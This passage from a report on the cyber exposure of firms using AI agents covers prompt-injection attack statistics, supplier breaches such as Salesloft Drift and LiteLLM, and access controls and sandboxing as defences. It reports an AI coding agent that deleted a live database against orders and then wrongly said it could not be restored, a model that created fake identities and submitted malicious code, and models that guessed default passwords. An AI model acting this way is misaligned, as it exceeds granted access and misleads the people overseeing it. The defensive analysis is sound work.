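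Scores also go out of date. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against it 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, according to The Decoder. The Fable 5.1 system card reports 4.8% for the same model on a version of the test with 670 newer attacks, though other changes to the test may explain part of the increase. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation.

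### What retries do to a low rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At 1% per attempt, that chance is about 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99% for 500. An attempt may require only an email, so a 1% success rate alone gives a firm little protection.

Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks, and these results can be compared with the formula.

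| Attempts | Formula, starting from 4.7% | Measured for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose an attacker tries ten firms, and each attempt has a 10% chance of success at one firm and no chance at the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on each firm, the attacker has almost certainly got into the one vulnerable firm, which is 10% of the total. If each attempt had a 1% chance at every firm, the attacker would be expected to get into about 63% of them.

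The Shade results show the same pattern. The attacker broke 18 of the 40 coding scenarios. If each attempt had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time, and the attacker would have broken about 39.

Attackers benefit from learning which methods work. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against several models came faster after about 4,000 to 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an effective method and were reusing it. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, and one template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* reports that, in a separate contest between attacking and defending agents, many of the 1,433 winning attacks shared patterns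 that carried over from one kind of application to another.

Across a group of firms, using similar agents affects the timing of losses more than the average. If an attacker sends one message to 1,000 firms and each has a 1% chance of a takeover, the expected number of takeovers is ten, whether or not the outcomes are correlated. But if the firms use similar agents, most messages may fail at every firm, and then one may succeed at several hundred in a day.

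David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack, and that a firm watching for failed tool calls might notice the early attempts. Suppose each failure has a 5% chance of getting the attacker shut out for good. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would then get in only about 17% of the time, however many messages they sent. If nobody reads the logs, failed attempts don't carry this risk.

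### Flaws found and firms harmed

Researchers found EchoLeak and the flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, Cursor and Amazon Q. Their demonstrations show that attackers could exploit these flaws, but not that any have. Organisations did lose credentials and data in the attacks on OAuth applications.

O'Reilly describes another real attack, which the security company Sysdig documented in late June 2026. Sysdig believes it was the first ransomware operation that an AI agent carried out from end to end. The attacker's agent got in through a flaw in Langflow, an open-source program for building AI agents. Langflow's developers had patched the flaw in April 2025, but the victim never updated the server. The agent collected keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI services, along with credentials for several cloud providers. It then moved on to other systems, encrypted 1,342 configuration records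 and deleted the originals. A person had set up the operation and supplied some credentials from an earlier breach.

Neither of these attacks needed prompt injection. Perhaps attackers don't bother with it while exposed secrets and unpatched servers are so easy to find. Injections may also go unreported because victims don't notice them. In the Gray Swan competition, concealing the attack was part of the task.

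The test results can't be turned into an estimate of losses. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages measure successful attempts in a test environment, not the probability of a breach at a customer. Estimating losses would also require the number of serious attempts a year and the cost of each successful one, and red-teaming doesn't measure either.

### Damage with no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development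 databases from live ones.

This report's definition of exposure excludes such a loss because nobody took over the agent. But an attacker who had taken it over could have deleted the same database. Separating the databases protects against both kinds of deletion. Lemkin's instruction could not prevent either, because the agent was still able to delete the database.

Newer models also overstep when no attacker is involved. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute.

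Anthropic also found that some of its training tasks accidentally rewarded models for guessing passwords. It then gave its models screen-control tasks that began at a login page, without supplying a password. Every production Claude model tested tried to get credentials in every task, for instance by guessing common pairs such as "admin" and "admin123". If a firm has left a default password in place, an agent like this could reach a system that nobody had given it access to.

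## When one supplier connects to many firms

Firms often connect agents to their business systems through another company's product. A shared supplier is a vendor or software component that many firms' agents or integrations run through. If a vendor stores its customers' credentials, an attacker who breaks into the vendor can use those credentials without attacking any customer directly.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

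Drift is a product of the sales-software company Salesloft. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* describes it as an AI chat agent for sales and leads. Customers could connect it to Salesforce, where many firms keep records of their clients, deals and support cases. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

The attackers got into Salesloft's GitHub account months before any customer lost data. They had access from March to June 2025 and downloaded code from several repositories, The Hacker News (2025) reported. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Salesloft disclosed this in September but did not explain how they had entered the GitHub account, according to CyberScoop. Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, said a single token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens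 of any organisation linked to Drift.

Google published *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) while the investigation was still under way. According to the report, the attackers used the tokens from 8 August until at least 18 August. Salesforce accepted their queries because the tokens were valid. The first queries counted each customer's accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases. Other queries retrieved the records themselves, and the attackers exported large volumes of data.

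The attackers then searched the data for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues believe this was the main purpose of the attack. A password pasted into a support case could give the attackers access to a system that had never been connected to Drift. When Google published the report, its incident responders had not seen anyone use the stolen credentials.

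A Python program automated the theft at each organisation. *Unpacking the Salesloft Incident* (Foulger, 2026) describes two American customers of the security company Darktrace. The attackers logged in to one on 17 August and the other on 18 August, from the same internet address, and sent nearly the same series of requests. At the second customer, they finished within a minute of logging in. Darktrace's software suggested disabling the account, but the customer had set the software to wait for a person to confirm.

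Google told CyberScoop that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, and Salesforce had mentioned only a "small number of customers". The true number of victims is uncertain because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and others may not have disclosed their losses.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and the attacks stopped. Customers still had to replace any passwords or keys in the copied data. Salesloft initially said the breach affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. But on 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google advised customers to treat every token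 stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

The attackers used Drift's tokens directly and did not need to manipulate its AI model. The damage came from Drift's connections, so a simple calendar app with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers.

### Klue, June 2026

Klue sells software that gives sales teams information about their competitors. *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers got into Klue with an old credential, stole customers' OAuth tokens and used them to impersonate Klue in the customers' Salesforce accounts. Klue's chief executive said the credential was associated with an integration service (The Hacker News, 2026).

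At least five security companies confirmed that the attackers had got into their Salesforce accounts: Huntress, ReliaQuest, Recorded Future, Jamf and Tanium. Their expertise couldn't protect tokens stored in Klue's systems, but it helped ReliaQuest notice the suspicious activity first and alert Klue. FINRA, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States, says in its *Cybersecurity Alert* that more than a dozen organisations confirmed they were affected. It lists nine platforms that customers had connected to Klue, including Slack, Zoom and Google Drive.

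Huntress said the attackers copied business contacts, price quotes and other sales data, but no passwords or payment card details. The damage to each customer therefore depended partly on the data that customer kept in the connected system. A firm whose staff had put passwords in Salesforce would have lost much more.

The attackers didn't need an AI agent for any of this. Agents make the problem worse mainly by giving firms a reason to connect more suppliers to more of their systems.

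### How attackers reached LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that passes requests from a firm's applications to AI models from different providers. A gateway like this often holds the firm's keys for all those providers. The attackers reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a security scanner from the company Aqua Security, which LiteLLM ran as part of its build process:

- **27–28 February:** An intruder stole credentials from Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies the intruder as an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw.
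- **1 March:** Aqua replaced the credentials it knew about, but not all at the same moment, and at least one remained usable.
- **19 March:** A criminal group called TeamPCP used the surviving access to add credential-stealing code to Trivy. Any build machine that ran the altered scanner could lose its secrets.
- **24 March:** Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes.

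CloudSEK's *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* (2026) notes that the public evidence supports the link between Trivy and LiteLLM but is incomplete. Nobody has published the record that would tie a particular stolen credential to the PyPI upload.

The second malicious version ran whenever Python started on a machine, even if no program used LiteLLM. A firm could also install it without choosing to, because some agent frameworks such as CrewAI and OpenHands install LiteLLM automatically. CloudSEK describes a case in which it arrived with a plugin running inside the coding tool Cursor. A mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which helped expose the attack.

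LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the attack did not affect customers of its cloud service or users of its official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway. The image specified exact versions of its components, so it didn't pick up the new release.

### What the count of 2,500 organisations measures

In August 2026 the security company CloudSEK reported that the campaign had potentially exposed more than 2,500 organisations. CloudSEK had obtained roughly 434,000 files the attackers had captured, and matched them to organisations using clues such as machine host names and developers' email domains. The Hacker News (2026) warns that the 2,500 figure is not a count of victims. A match indicates whose system a file came from, but not that anyone used the credentials in it.

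The total is also a poor measure of the damage from LiteLLM, because most of it reflects the earlier attack on Trivy. SOCRadar examined 2,188 of the organisation records and found that 2,085 (95%) showed the attackers collecting data before 24 March, and the malicious LiteLLM versions did not exist before that date. This contradicts GitGuardian (2026), which sells tools for finding exposed secrets and attributed the whole haul to LiteLLM's 40 minutes on PyPI. The remaining 103 records do not give the number of LiteLLM victims either, because some organisations that had already lost data through Trivy may also have installed LiteLLM.

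The number of exposed organisations could also be higher than 2,500. The security company Hudson Rock matched captured files to 2,488 corporate domains, but GitGuardian reports that many other files contained database passwords and cloud credentials with nothing to identify their owner.

Some organisations did suffer confirmed harm. The AI company Mercor said the malicious LiteLLM versions had affected it. CERT-EU, the cyber security service for EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that attackers had used the Trivy compromise to get into a European Commission cloud account, from which they took about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* discusses Mercor, the Commission and four other organisations, including Cisco and S&P Global. Its explanations of how the attackers got into each one are mostly inferred from the captured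 files.

### LiteLLM's separate breach in October 2026

LiteLLM published another malicious version in October, after a different sequence of mistakes. GitGuardian found no source linking the two incidents.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when LiteLLM accidentally published a master key in a public GitHub repository. The key gave access to the Agent Platform, which LiteLLM uses to run its own agents. The team removed the key from the repository about three hours later and decided to revoke it, but never did. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there.

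LiteLLM had put the token there so that its agents could propose changes to code. But the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, and nobody had narrowed its permissions, so it gave the attacker control of every repository. A token that could only propose changes would have been far less useful to the attacker. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an agent's excess access spreading harm to other firms.

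The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers. A LiteLLM release normally needs approval from an account locked to a physical device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used the stolen tokens to do both, and on 21 October LiteLLM's own release process published malicious version 1.107.0.

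An outside researcher reported the attack within half an hour, and PyPI quarantined the package after about an hour and 45 minutes. This time the attacker also got malicious versions into the public Docker images, which had been safe in March. LiteLLM reported that customers using its private enterprise release were unaffected.

### The effect on an average year and a bad year

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of a takeover, and each takeover costs $1 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × $1 million, or $10 million a year, whether the takeovers happen independently or all at once.

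The standard deviation, which measures how far a year's loss tends to be from the average, is very different in the two cases:

- **Independent failures:** $1 million × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $3.1 million
- **One supplier failing for everyone:** $1 billion × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $99.5 million

If failures are independent, the firms' combined loss is between $4 million and $16 million in roughly 19 years out of 20. If all 1,000 firms depend on one supplier, they lose nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Sharing a supplier therefore reduces losses in most years but makes the worst year far more expensive.

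The firms could also be split equally among several suppliers. In the table below, each supplier has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, and a failure affects all of that supplier's customers.

| Number of suppliers | Firms per supplier | Chance that at least one supplier fails in a year | Loss from one failure | Standard deviation of yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | Over 99.99% | $1 million | $3.1 million |
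| 100 | 10 | 63% | $10 million | $9.9 million |
| 10 | 100 | 9.6% | $100 million | $31.5 million |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | $1 billion | $99.5 million |

The expected loss is $10 million in every row.

Now suppose adoption doubles to 2,000 firms. The expected loss doubles to $20 million whether the firms fail independently or share a supplier. With independent failures, the standard deviation rises only to about $4.4 million, because good and bad luck at different firms partly cancel out. If the new firms all join the same supplier, the standard deviation doubles to about $199 million, and a failure at that supplier costs $2 billion. Adoption through a shared supplier therefore adds much more to the worst year's loss than to the average year's.

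The risk of a shared failure is also hard to estimate from past losses. A supplier with a 1% yearly chance of failure has a 90% chance of going ten years without one, and an insurer that looked only at those ten years would conclude that the risk was close to zero. If the insurer covered all 1,000 firms and failures were independent, $20 million would be enough to pay the claims in more than 99% of years. If the firms shared the supplier, the insurer would need $1 billion in the year it failed.

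### Testing the model against real suppliers

The model assumes that a supplier's failure hits every customer, which rarely happens. In March, a firm could get the malicious version of LiteLLM only by installing it during a short period, and users of the official Docker image never received it. If a failure reached 30% of customers, the average loss in the example would be $3 million and the worst year would cost $300 million, which is still much more than independent failures would plausibly cost in a year.

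A supplier may also be better defended than its customers, which would make a billion-dollar loss less likely but no smaller. If the supplier's yearly chance of failure were 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss would fall to $1 million. The standard deviation would still be about $31.6 million, ten times the figure for independent failures at the original 1%.

The three companies' mistakes were fairly ordinary. Klue had an old credential that still worked, and LiteLLM failed to revoke a key it knew it had exposed. But attackers broke into all three suppliers, so these cases are weak evidence of how well the typical supplier protects itself. A supplier that holds hundreds of customers' tokens is also a more valuable target than any one of those customers, and may attract more capable attackers.

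The model understates the average loss because it replaces each firm's own risk with the supplier's, whereas a real firm usually has both. After a firm connected Drift to Salesforce, an attacker could still steal an employee's password. If each firm kept its own 1% risk and added a 0.1% risk from a shared supplier, the expected loss would rise to about $11 million. The supplier would account for only about a tenth of that expected loss, but nearly all of the loss in the worst year.

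A shared supplier can also respond for all its customers at once. Salesloft and Salesforce could revoke every customer's Drift tokens without waiting for hundreds of security teams to act. One customer that spots an attack can protect the rest by warning the supplier, as ReliaQuest may have done with Klue. If 1,000 firms were broken into separately, each would have to discover its own breach.

When a supplier cuts off access centrally, customers lose the service while it investigates. The integration between Salesforce and Salesloft was not restored until 7 September, according to SecurityWeek, more than two weeks after the companies revoked Drift's tokens.

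It also can't recover what attackers have already copied. In July 2026, more than three months after the Trivy and LiteLLM attacks, the FBI warned that criminals were likely to use the stolen credentials long after the original compromise. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the compromised keys and found they still worked, although the organisation insisted it had replaced them. A supplier's failure like this exposes its customers at about the same time, but their losses may be spread over months and depend on how quickly each customer replaces its keys.

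Patching has a similar weakness when customers run the software themselves. A supplier can publish one fix, but attackers can study it to find the flaw before every customer has installed it. LiteLLM says AI agents have made this easier. It plans to share fixes for the most severe flaws privately with organisations before publishing them.

Counting suppliers can make firms look more independent than they are. Two firms might buy agents from different vendors whose software depends on LiteLLM, or use different gateways whose developers both run Trivy. In the table, ten suppliers that all relied on one vulnerable component would behave more like a single supplier whenever that component failed.

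In its alert on Klue, FINRA tells brokerage firms to check whether they or their critical vendors use Klue, and to review how they would respond to a breach at a third party. The alert covers vendor management but not concentration in AI suppliers. A firm that follows the advice can find its own connections to a supplier, but it usually can't see how many other firms have the same ones. An insurer or regulator would need that number to estimate how bad the worst year could be.

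## Limits on access and what they prevent

In an example from OpenAI's guide, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The agent is allowed to read the private repository, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, which is a proposed change for other people to review. But the repository contains an instruction to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. If the agent follows that instruction, the damage depends on limits outside the model.

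### A separate identity and access for one task

If the agent runs on the developer's account, the planted instruction can direct it to anything the developer can open, and its actions will appear in the logs as the developer's. OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate both recommend giving each agent its own identity. The Directorate also wants firms to keep a registry of approved agents and refuse access to unlisted ones. The firm can then tell which agent switched off the test, and can block it without blocking the developer. But a separate identity doesn't reduce the agent's access unless the new account has fewer permissions than the developer's.

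Limiting an agent's access to what its task requires reduces cyber exposure. In OpenAI's design, a developer's request creates a task token, which the agent's software exchanges for narrower credentials, each for a particular resource and action. If the task is to fix a parser bug, these credentials would let the agent read one repository and propose a change to it. An attacker could still hide something harmful in the proposed fix and hope the reviewer misses it.

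*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much access a firm could remove. A language model wrote 600 synthetic requests from employees of a fictional software company, then labelled which of 15 permissions each one needed. Most needed only two to four. An engineering agent summarising a wiki page needed one, although its role allowed twelve others. Noyan has not yet tested the system that would grant these permissions, so the numbers show what a firm could remove if it always correctly predicted which permissions a request needed.

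Access limits often block plausible requests. In the first version of the dataset, 46 such requests needed a permission that the company's rules denied to the requesting department. The finance team, for example, had no access to the issue tracker. Noyan loosened some rules and clarified others, which left three conflicts. At a real firm, each conflict would have kept an agent from finishing its job.

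Permissions are even harder to set for open-ended work. An agent investigating an outage may start with a support ticket, then need to read the code, and then need to run it. A system that sets permissions based on the first request must either block the agent partway through or grant broad access in advance.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes tasks that have no single minimum permission, because either of two permissions would be enough and neither includes the other. Microsoft's privilege ratings can put both at the same level. The firm then has to choose which data to expose.

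Developers can also train a model to use less of the access it has. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of runs it completed safely rose from 64% to 98%, and errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These results are for the selected training run. Tu and Tu say such training does not replace permission checks or isolation.

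### Credentials that expire

An agent can't reveal its keys, even if a planted instruction tells it to, when a separate program holds them and attaches them to requests without showing them to the model. If an attacker steals a token some other way, a short lifetime limits how long it can be used. Neither measure stops an attacker who is steering the agent while it works, because the program holding the keys will keep attaching them to the agent's requests.

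Expiry also protects against permissions left over from earlier in a task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted one unit of exposure for every permission that was open during a step that didn't need it. For example, a job might have three steps: read a file, change a setting and send a message. If the agent holds all three permissions throughout, two are unnecessary at each step, for a total of 6. If it gets each permission when first needed and keeps it, the total is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each permission expires after its step, the total is 0.

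Yu and colleagues then applied four policies to 12 synthetic workflows of four to seven steps. The table gives averages per workflow.

| Policy | Total exposure | Exposure from permissions the task had finished with | Permissions still open at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything available in that area of work | 117.33 | 13 | 22.33 |
| Everything the task needs, from the start | 26 | 13 | 5.5 |
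| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 13 | 13 | 5.5 |
| Each permission for one step only | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Limiting an agent's access to what its task required removed 78% of the exposure, but none of the exposure from permissions left over from finished steps. Yu and colleagues demonstrated the risk of leftover permissions with a small model, Qwen2 7B, handling simulated email. After the agent sent an approved message, it received a fake delivery receipt containing instructions to send another message to an outsider. The agent sent the second message in all nine runs where it still had permission to send, and in none of the three where that permission had expired. It finished its real task in every run.

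The zeros in the last row are a best case, because that policy used an answer key listing what each step needed. The workflows also never needed the same permission twice, whereas an agent fixing a parser will go back to the code many times and would need a new grant each time.

### Isolated code and restricted connections

To test its fix, the agent has to run code, possibly including the attacker's package. Isolation means running that code in an environment where it can write only to a small workspace and can't access the rest of the developer's machine. If the environment also contains no cloud keys, the package has little to steal except the code in the workspace. A restriction on outbound connections, usually a list of permitted addresses, stops the package from sending that code to the attacker's server.

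The attacker can still damage the workspace or send data through a permitted address, as the EchoLeak researchers did with a Microsoft service. The obvious route here is the site that hosts the repository, because the agent must be able to reach it. If the bad package is in a public library on the permitted list, the firm needs a separate rule about which packages the agent may install.

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the downsides of these restrictions. The researchers, who work at Accomplish AI, gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks under three policies. The first gave agents root access, meaning full control of the machine. The second removed only root access. The third also made most files read-only, limited outbound connections to a fixed list and reduced privileges further.

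Under the strictest policy, every agent solved fewer tasks and cost more to run. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, while its cost rose 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose 167%.

For the two models with published results at each level, losing root access did most of the damage to success rates:

| | Full control | No root access | Strictest policy |
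|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, tasks solved | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, cost of all 89 tasks | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
| Grok 4.5, tasks solved | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5, cost of all 89 tasks | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

The extra restrictions on files and connections barely changed how many tasks these models solved, though they made Grok much more expensive. A firm that already runs its agents without root access might therefore lose little performance by adding these restrictions.

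The losses probably overstate what a typical firm would suffer. Seven of the 89 tasks required something the strictest policy forbade, which could account for up to 7.9 percentage points of any agent's loss. The agents also weren't told about the restrictions, which appeared only as ordinary errors, so they may have wasted time on approaches that could never work. Davidovich and colleagues measured the lost work but not the attacks prevented, so their results can't show whether the restrictions are worthwhile.

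### Limits on combinations of actions

An agent's work may require it both to read confidential files and to send email. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) built a gateway that sits between the agent and its tools and records what the agent has done in the current session. If the agent has read confidential data, the gateway can block it from sending anything outside the firm. The gateway also checks each action against the declared task. When an agent passes work to a second agent, the gateway can narrow the permissions passed along but never widen them.

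Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controlled the model. The test inserted a harmful action after the agent's first legitimate one in 609 combinations of task and attack across simulated office, banking, travel and messaging systems.

| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the system | 0% |
| Deleting things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
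| Changing records or bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In separate runs, the gateway cut the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the refused actions. Without approvals, the rate fell most for banking tasks, from 68.8% to 50.0%, and fell 4 points for travel tasks.

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the harmful action was of the same type as the legitimate task, such as adding a calendar entry when the user had asked for one. The other four succeeded because no rule prohibited reading a file and then deleting it. In another benchmark, removing a single rule raised the success rate of data theft from 0% to 39.9%. An attacker can also read the data in one session and send it in the next, because the gateway does not carry its record over between sessions.

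Simpler rules can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted actions on a simulated banking agent. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80% because the list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. Both models had already resisted every attack in the test without the list, so it had no successful attacks to prevent. The test had only 20 task-and-attack pairs per condition, but an invoice agent would face the same problem. A first payment to an unknown account could be for a new supplier or part of a fraud, and a firm would do better to have somebody check these payments than to block them all.

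A firm could instead derive the rules from normal use. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) generated rules from 60 normal runs of each of two agent applications. On new, artificially generated inputs, the rules caught 18 of 20 violations but blocked 8 of 80 normal runs. At that rate, a firm running 1,000 legitimate tasks a day would have to sort out about 100 interruptions.

These tests used different attacks, tasks and definitions of success, so they can't be used to rank the products. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed criteria for judging such limits. It argues that they should measure wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

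### Approval by a person

In the parser example, the last barrier is the person who reviews the pull request. The agent can propose a change that switches off the security test, but the change can't be merged until the reviewer approves it.

Human approval works as a limit only if the agent can't skip it. An instruction to "always ask before deleting" is only text in the model's input, and an attacker may get the model to ignore it. In Muruaga's design, an approval is a single-use token that works only for the exact action the person saw. The Australian Signals Directorate says that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

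Approval also can't undo a sensitive read, as in OpenAI's example of the agent that drafts replies to customers.

Users who click "approve" all day also stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but a user who has approved a long run of them is unlikely to check the next one closely.

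Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default on several plans. In this mode, Claude asks for approval less often and works longer without interruption. The company reports that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every safety measure it tested. It also reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted the mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to welcome the safety result.

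I think people should review a few serious actions, such as merging code or paying a new supplier, rather than every command. OpenAI recommends showing the reviewer what the action will change and where any data will go, details that a prompt like "Allow access to GitHub?" leaves out.

### Revocation

Once the firm notices the planted instruction, it has to stop the agent and cancel its access. OpenAI treats these as separate operations. Ending the task may leave a working token with another service, such as the system that builds the software, and cancelling the token doesn't stop a build that has already started. The firm then needs to check that nothing is still running.

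Revoking a credential can't recover copied data, and it may come too late to prevent the copying. In the Drift attack, the intruders finished with one customer within a minute of logging in, so even a one-hour token would have given them plenty of time. Quick revocation would still have protected the customers they hadn't reached. By contrast, the company had more than four months to revoke LiteLLM's exposed master key before an attacker used it.

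### How many firms use these limits

Few firms seem to have replaced permanent access with just-in-time access, which the system grants for a task and then withdraws. O'Reilly cites a January 2026 survey of 500 US security practitioners by CyberArk, which sells access-control software. Only 1% had fully implemented just-in-time access for privileged accounts, and 91% said at least half of their privileged access was always on.

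"Fully" is a demanding standard, and the survey covered privileged access in general, not only agents. Delinea, another vendor, found less extreme results in its own survey, with 16% of organisations using just-in-time authorisation and 34% using long-lived credentials. In the same survey, 74% said standing access for software and agents is necessary to keep systems running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. If those answers are sincere, many firms know about the better method but don't believe they can use it yet.

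Some firms can't apply limits because they don't know which agents they have. According to Netwrix, also a vendor, 76% of organisations don't fully govern or monitor their non-human identities.

All three companies sell products for the problems they measured, and independent figures are hard to find. The closest is Huang and colleagues' study of published Model Context Protocol servers, which also found that basic controls are often missing, but it examined code rather than firms.

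### What official bodies recommend

The most detailed official advice is the May 2026 guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its partner agencies. It recommends most of the limits above, including a separate identity for each agent, isolation, and both just-in-time credentials and human approval for high-impact actions. It also tells firms to prevent agents from changing their own privileges or altering logs.

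Its broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out many products already on sale, including agents that trigger payments. The document is guidance, so firms are not required to follow it.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Concept Paper on AI Agent Identity, Authorization Controls* describes a possible project to demonstrate how organisations can identify and authorise agents, with public comments due by 2 April 2026. NIST also has an AI Agent Standards Initiative with its AI centre, CAISI, which has published a summary of the responses it received about agent security. None of this yet gives firms an agent-specific standard to meet. But NIST's general catalogue of security controls already includes least privilege and protection of network boundaries, and Davidovich and colleagues based their strictest policy on that catalogue.

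OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The risks on the list include abuse of identities and privileges, misuse of tools, compromised suppliers and unexpected code execution. O'Reilly maps the 2026 incidents it describes to these four categories. A firm can use the list to check a design for gaps, but the list isn't evidence that any particular control works.

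### Agents that help defenders

Software can work under tighter limits than people would accept. An employee who had to request new access for every step of a job would soon give up or find a way around the system, but an agent can make these requests automatically. Muruaga's checks took less than a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases, not counting network delays. If firms redesigned their systems around such checks, an agent could have less access than the employee who used to do the work.

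AI can also help decide what access to grant. A human expert relabelled 60 of the requests in Noyan's synthetic dataset without seeing the model's answers, and disagreed with the model on 20. After reviewing those 20, the expert decided that the model had been right in 10 and their own label in 8, with 2 unclear. This suggests that a model could do much of the tedious work of reviewing permissions, although the expert was judging their own labels.

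For incident response, OpenAI suggests using agents to reconstruct what happened and recommend how to contain it. It would let them act automatically only within limits approved in advance. It gives no figures for the time saved. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports Australian advice to isolate the agents and increase their autonomy only as confidence in them grows.

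Patching could bring a larger benefit. The victim of the Langflow ransomware attack had gone more than a year without installing an available fix, and an agent that only installed updates could have closed that vulnerability. But such an agent needs powerful access. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate, a firm gives a patching agent broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. If the agent had permission to install patches but not to change the logs, it could have installed the patch without destroying the evidence.

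## How fast firms and critical sectors are deploying agents

The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* reports that 19.8% of American businesses used AI in the period ending 3 May 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey, which opened on 4 May. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations used AI regularly. Both figures can include firms that use only a chatbot, so neither is the share of firms with agents.

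### What each source counts

A firm might let staff use a chatbot, pay for a subscription, try an agent in one department, use it for live business and then extend it to other teams. The main sources measure different stages of this process. The Census Bureau asks about any use of AI in the previous two weeks. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, counts the customers of Ramp, an expense-management company, that paid for an AI product in a given month. Tinkoff and colleagues asked whether organisations were experimenting with agents, piloting them or scaling them. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched GitHub projects for traces of coding agents. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, scored the annual reports of the large American companies in that index.

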